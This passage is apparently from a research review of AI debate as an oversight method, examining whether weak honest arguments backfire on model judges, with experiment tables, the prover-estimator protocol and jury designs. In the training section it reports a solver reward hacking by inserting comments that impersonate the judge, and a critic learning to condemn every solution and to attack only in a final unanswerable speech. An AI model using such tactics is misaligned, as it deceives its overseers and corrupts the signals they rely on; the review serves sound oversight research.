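| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The results are somewhere between copying the critic and ignoring it. If the judges had copied the critic, they would have scored 1 when it was right and 0 when it was wrong. If they had reacted against bad criticism, they should have done well when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think much of debate's benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that is better than they are at spotting errors.

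Question difficulty could produce the same pattern. Critics and judges probably both make more mistakes on hard questions, so a judge that ignored the critic could still be right on 90% of the questions the critic got right and 56% of those it got wrong. Elasky and colleagues give this selection problem as a reason not to compare one pair with another, because a better critic makes fewer mistakes and makes them on harder questions. The problem also applies to the comparison within each pair.

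There is better evidence that the more capable judges follow the critic. On the researchers' main measure, judges in the three pairs that benefited from debate scored within three points of their critics, and adding the critic's comment changed many of the judges' verdicts on wrong solutions. But a judge can follow a critic because it has checked that the criticism is sound, and the results don't show how often judges followed a critic whose reasoning was poor.

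An honest debater with a weak argument is like a critic that correctly rejects a solution but gives bad reasons. In these cases, a judge that mostly copies the critic's verdict would be more accurate, because the verdict is right, but a judge that pays attention to the reasons might become more confident in the wrong solution. Elasky and colleagues have published their transcripts and the judges' verdicts, so someone could find these cases and compare the verdicts with and without the critic.

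### The argument over macro-F1

The size of debate's benefit depends on how one scores the judges. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1. It starts with a score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Here TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. This score is then averaged with the same score for identifying wrong solutions.

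In a comment on the June update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that use both verdicts about equally often. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the judge guesses. Its macro-F1 is 0.5 if it accepts half of the solutions and about 0.4 if it accepts 90% of them, though its accuracy is 50% either way. Since judges accept more solutions in consultancy than in debate, debate could score better even if it gave judges no useful information.

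Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite bias when most solutions are correct. In the Claude experiment, a judge that accepted every solution would be right 60.8% of the time. They also calculated that, for the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of 1.1 points. The actual gap was 14 points, so the bias in macro-F1 explains little of it.

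Their accuracy figures support this. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 points for the Gemini and Claude pairs and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. On mathematics, which they added in the update, it raised accuracy by 5.0 points for gpt-oss and 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair. The size of the benefit varies a lot. For example, when the researchers simplified the larger Qwen judge's instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's lead in macro-F1 on code fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

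The commenter also said that a critic who can agree is closer to an assistant for the judge than to an opponent. Such a critic has no reason to make the kind of forced, unconvincing case that can backfire, so we can infer little from its good results about debates where one side must keep arguing regardless of its own view.

### Judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues used assigned answers and showed language models debates from the same collection they used with people, including the one about supersonic aircraft. The models could already answer many of the questions, so the researchers told some judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one, for example, that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the debates, and the average confidence of those given the false belief.

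| Judge | Accuracy, true belief | Accuracy, false belief | Confidence, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 83 → 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 77 → 75 |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 87 → 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% | 96 → 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 94 → 88 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 had the false belief, they chose the wrong answer more often after debate, even though they had just read a case for the right one. But weak honest arguments probably weren't the cause, because the same debates made GPT-5.2 almost perfectly accurate when it had the true belief.

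Disagreement with the honest debater's conclusion is a better explanation, though the judges may also have been role-playing. Their instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction, so these results don't necessarily show how it would treat a belief of its own.

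The drop in confidence is also evidence against backfire. Nearly all the Claude and GPT-5.2 judges with the false belief were wrong after the debate, so the group's average confidence is a good guide to how confident the mistaken judges were. More of the group were wrong after the debate than before it, but their average confidence was slightly lower.

Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, behaved differently. When it was given a false belief by the strongest method, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1% and its average confidence rose from 93.2 to 98.3. When it had the true belief, its accuracy also fell, from 83.5% to 70.9%. The honest arguments may have backfired, since the model moved toward the wrong answer in both cases.

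But the order of the arguments made a large difference. When the model was given a true belief in a simpler way, its accuracy rose from 81.5% to 89.6% if the honest argument came first, and fell to 58.6% if it came second. The arguments were equally strong in both orders. With a false belief, the model's accuracy fell in both orders, but much more when the honest argument came second. The model's preference for whichever argument it read first therefore explains at least part of the harm.

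Carro and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 in consultancies. When it had the false belief, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy but fell after debate. Half of the consultants argued for the right answer, and the published averages don't separate them from the rest, so this difference doesn't show that the honest debater did harm.

### Weak evidence in old criminal trials

If model judges show the weak evidence effect, as people sometimes do, a weak honest argument could make them more confident in the wrong answer. Two studies from June 2026 offer some evidence, although neither used debates.

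In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to act as the court in criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. In one case, George Gowens was accused of robbing Ann Griffiths of a banknote. She testified that he had torn a note from her hand and put it in his pocket, which is strong evidence if true. She also said that she had not been drunk, which is weaker evidence of his guilt.

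The researchers divided the evidence in each trial into three rounds. The models saw the most incriminating evidence either first or last, but all had seen the same evidence by the end. In general, stronger evidence of guilt made the models more likely to convict. In the first round, for example, GPT-5 convicted 87% of defendants when it saw the most incriminating evidence and 22% when it saw the least.

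Conviction rates fell sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence. This resembles the weak evidence effect, but some of the "weak" evidence may have pointed to innocence, because the researchers ranked evidence on a scale from supporting guilt to contradicting it. In that case, a fall in convictions would be reasonable.

Even if all the later evidence had pointed to guilt, the model might have been averaging the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up. A model that averages would become less sure of guilt whenever a weak item followed a strong one, without inferring anything about what the prosecution had left out. To test for the weak evidence effect, Cheng and colleagues would need to compare the model's belief just before and just after seeing evidence that slightly favours guilt, and leave out all other evidence from the comparison.

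### Varying the quality of the evidence

The other study, *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026), does vary the strength of a counterargument. Qi and Lerman asked four models how strongly they agreed with 12 health claims, on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a counterclaim to its own opinion. The researchers presented this counterclaim with one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and one of four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. The model then rated the original claim again.

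Their measure, trust elasticity, is

TE = d(s₁ − s₀) / (a × e).

Here s₀ and s₁ are the model's ratings before and after the counterclaim, and d is 1 or −1, chosen so that a move toward the counterclaim is positive. The authority of the source, a, and the quality of the evidence, e, each range from 1 to 4. A negative score means the counterclaim backfired and the model moved further from it.

Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire. The models barely moved on clearly false claims, and no claim had a negative average shift. The models generally moved toward the counterclaim when the original claim was exaggerated or overly absolute.

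Frequent backfire under the weakest conditions would have lowered these averages a lot. A one-point move away from a counterclaim with the weakest source and evidence scores −1, while a one-point move toward a counterclaim with the strongest source and evidence scores only 1/16, or about 0.06. Occasional backfire and small changes could still have gone unnoticed, because the researchers used the most common rating from ten attempts on a seven-point scale.

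Qi and Lerman compared each model's opinion with and without the counterclaim, which is the right kind of baseline for measuring backfire. But the models hadn't first read someone else's case for the wrong answer, and they had no particular reason to think the presenter had chosen the best evidence available. In the stick contest, weak evidence backfired only among people who expected the contestants to show their strongest stick first. A model judging a debate might similarly expect debaters to present their strongest arguments first.

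It should be easier to test whether weak counterarguments make judges more confident in the wrong answer with models than with people, because a model can judge the same question many times with no memory of its earlier verdicts. But the debate studies by Elasky, Carro and their colleagues did not test counterarguments of different strengths against the same case for the wrong answer.

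## Changes to debate that could stop a weak counterargument from misleading the judge

Nobody has tested whether any change to debate stops weak counterarguments from backfiring, but researchers have tested several changes that address the possible causes. Training helps models give better answers, but it doesn't reliably make their correct objections more convincing. In theory, a newer form of debate no longer requires the honest side to find a hidden error. Telling the judge how well a debater usually argues would be much simpler, but this is only a suggestion so far.

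### Training debaters to argue better

Honest debaters in the story experiments often lost because they missed the evidence they needed, so an obvious remedy is to train better debaters. Arnesen and colleagues note that an earlier attempt, described in a 2023 Anthropic progress update, did not make judges significantly more accurate. Their own training in 2024 significantly improved judges' accuracy on questions about stories the judge couldn't see. A member of the team said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only procedure in which stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy.

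Those debaters defended assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind instead trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to write its own solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If it accepted a solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

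They also trained a solver without a critic, and it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). For instance, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge. The judge accepted more and more of its solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on new problems.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy |
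|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also read a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, but avoiding the later decline matters more because, without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The main drawback is that training with a critic takes longer.

### Does training favour the honest side?

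In this format, the critic is on the honest side when the solution is wrong and on the dishonest side when the solution is right. Training rewards the critic for winning in both cases. Most critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but agreeing reduced their reward, and late in training they rarely did it.

In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they can also leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

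The researchers then trained critics using the correct answers. Critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or was inconsistent. A model can therefore learn to recognize a wrong answer without learning to persuade a weaker judge that it is wrong, so further training may not fix weak counterarguments.

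In a separate 2026 project, training made dishonest criticism more effective. Two copies of Qwen3-30B debated solutions to math problems before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The solutions became more accurate, but in the longer debates the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it agreed with a solution at first and attacked it only in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The project ran each training method only once, and the solver could already solve most of the problems, so the critic may have had few real errors to find.

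In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training, which takes less compute than actually training a model. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the favoured solutions more accurate, but favouring the most persuasive critiques made almost no further difference. The main experiment had only 28 problems, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

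The group also noticed something close to backfire. To save money, it had turned off the critics' private reasoning, so they worked out their objections in front of the judge. A critic would often announce several flaws, realize that they weren't flaws, and only then find a real one. By then the judge was suspicious of everything the critic said. Letting critics think privately first should prevent this, and the only obvious drawback is the extra computing time. But Arcadia Alignment didn't measure how much harm the false starts did.

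### Debate without having to find the error

Better arguing can't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that a long argument contains an error but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this case. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true. In outline, a debate goes as follows:

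1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including for combinations of them. The prover gains if the new probabilities show that it was right about the old one, and loses if they show the opposite.
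4. The prover chooses one of the claims, and the two models repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, a person judges one small claim directly.

The prover's reward in the last round is

a(t − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, and t is 1 if the person finds it true and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if it said p was too high, and 0 if it said p was about right. The estimator receives the opposite amount.

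Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of which must be true, and one is false. If nobody can tell which, the estimator can say that each step is 90% likely to be true but that there is no chance that all ten are. The prover picks a step and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the step is true and loses 0.9 the one time that it is false, so its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

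The estimator has rejected the conclusion without having to find the error. If all ten steps were true, it would lose 0.1 every time with the same estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can stop a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each argument is broken into only a few claims at a time. The honest prover's side of the guarantee has two conditions. It must know the answer to every smaller claim it raises, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the smaller claims can't create a large doubt about the conclusion:

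chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

Here ε is the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. ρ is 10 for an argument with ten steps that must all be true, and 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Correct but sensitive arguments, such as many mathematical proofs, may therefore earn too little reward to be useful in training.

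This method would help with backfire because the judge only checks a small claim at the end and no longer has to interpret an opponent's failure to find an error. But the guarantee assumes that the estimator can draw on abilities like the prover's, so it doesn't cover cases where a less capable opponent overlooks something the prover knows. It also applies to average rewards over many debates, so it doesn't ensure that someone who reads a single debate will reach the right verdict.

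The theory's main theorem also contained an error, which came from the original definition of stability and was corrected in a July 2026 revision. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to construct one without the true answers. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), were the first to train language models with the full method. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but the incentives still went wrong.

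### Telling the judge about the debater's record

A weak argument misleads a judge most when she overrates the debater making it. One remedy is to tell her how that debater has performed on similar questions. In the earlier example of a judge who overrated a poor debater, knowing this would have prevented most of the increase in her confidence in the wrong answer.

The record would have to include how often the debater argues weakly when it is right and how often it does so when it is wrong. A general accuracy figure might not be enough. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that GPT-4 was usually right, but overall they didn't improve on its answers.

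This suggestion is untested. It has some indirect support from the stick contest and the fictional university reference, where people's reactions to weak evidence depended on what they expected of the person presenting it. Elasky and colleagues propose a related check. Before using debate at all, developers would measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. These measurements predicted when debate helped in their experiments, but they tested only five pairs of models and call this a hypothesis.

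A record could also make backfire worse. Developers can compile one only from questions with known answers, and those may be easier than the questions they need debate for. A debater that argues well on easy questions would earn a good record, and the judge would expect too much of it on hard ones. A good record also wouldn't protect the judge from a debater that deliberately argued badly.

### Letting the judge reject both sides

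A judge who must choose between two answers may treat one debater's failure as support for the other's answer. The rules could instead let her say that neither debater has made a good enough case. If one of the two answers must be right, this verdict would mean that she is undecided, not that both answers are wrong.

The evidence for letting the judge reject both solutions or declare a draw is discouraging. In Elasky and Nakasako's first study, the judge could reject both solutions, but debate still made it accept more solutions that failed the tests. The DeepMind researchers also allowed draws in early training runs, which did no better than training without a critic.

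Backfire also weakens the rule of leaving the judge undecided whenever her confidence is low, because it raises her confidence and so makes her least likely to hold back in the cases where she should. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human judgments made with at least 85% confidence, they discarded 72% of the judgments, and a quarter of those they kept were still wrong.

### Asking for a probability before and after each speech

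Asking the judge for a probability before and after every speech would show when an argument pushed her away from the answer it supported. The probabilities that Michael and colleagues recorded after each round couldn't show this, because each round included speeches from both sides.

When a speech makes the judge more confident in the answer it argues against, she could be asked whether she would have been less sure of that answer if the debater had said nothing. She might realize that she was penalizing the debater for failing to produce an argument. No study has tested this either. Asking for ratings during the debate could also affect her final judgment, as it did in Wojciechowski and colleagues' experiments.

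A stricter rule would forbid the judge from counting a speech against the side that gave it. That would rule out backfire by definition, but it would also protect dishonest debaters. Weak arguments probably support wrong answers more often than right ones, so a judge who had to ignore their weakness would lose useful evidence.

### Using several judges

Using several judges could help if a weak argument misleads only some of them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as summarized by Carro and colleagues, warn that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting mistakes that judges tend to make in the same direction. They suggest that diverse juries could reduce this risk, but expect little benefit from judges who share the same biases.

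The arithmetic of majority voting shows why diversity matters. The table assumes that the judges decide independently and are equally likely to be right.

| Chance that each judge is right | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 29% |

If a weak counterargument leaves most judges favouring the wrong answer, a larger jury is more likely to get it wrong. The stick contest suggests that this could happen, because weak evidence backfired among a group that made up most of the participants. Rhetorical tricks may also lead judges to make the same mistake. Each of the four kinds of trick that Liu and colleagues tested seemed to move verdicts by 7 to 11 points toward the side using it, though only the combined effect was statistically significant.

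Juries of similar language models have been only slightly more accurate than the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of whether answers are correct, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Carro and colleagues compared juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with juries of seven drawn from five different models. In both kinds of jury, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a true general belief and others to hold a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised the mixed juries' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the identical juries' accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in the mixed juries also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

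Discussion can also lead a judge who is right to switch to the wrong answer. On the juries of three identical models, judges in the minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time when they held it, but adopted it only 8.6% of the time when they didn't. On the mixed juries this pattern reversed, to 11.1% and 27.8%. Forcing the identical juries to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, so it is probably safer to let judges vote separately, as the human judges did in the voting analysis.

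More judges also cost more to run, and Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from using seven models instead of three. Choosing judges who expect different things of the debaters might guard against backfire better than adding more judges, but nobody has tried this. The debaters in these experiments also argued for fixed statements, so the results don't show how well a jury would judge a debater that looked for claims all the jurors get wrong.
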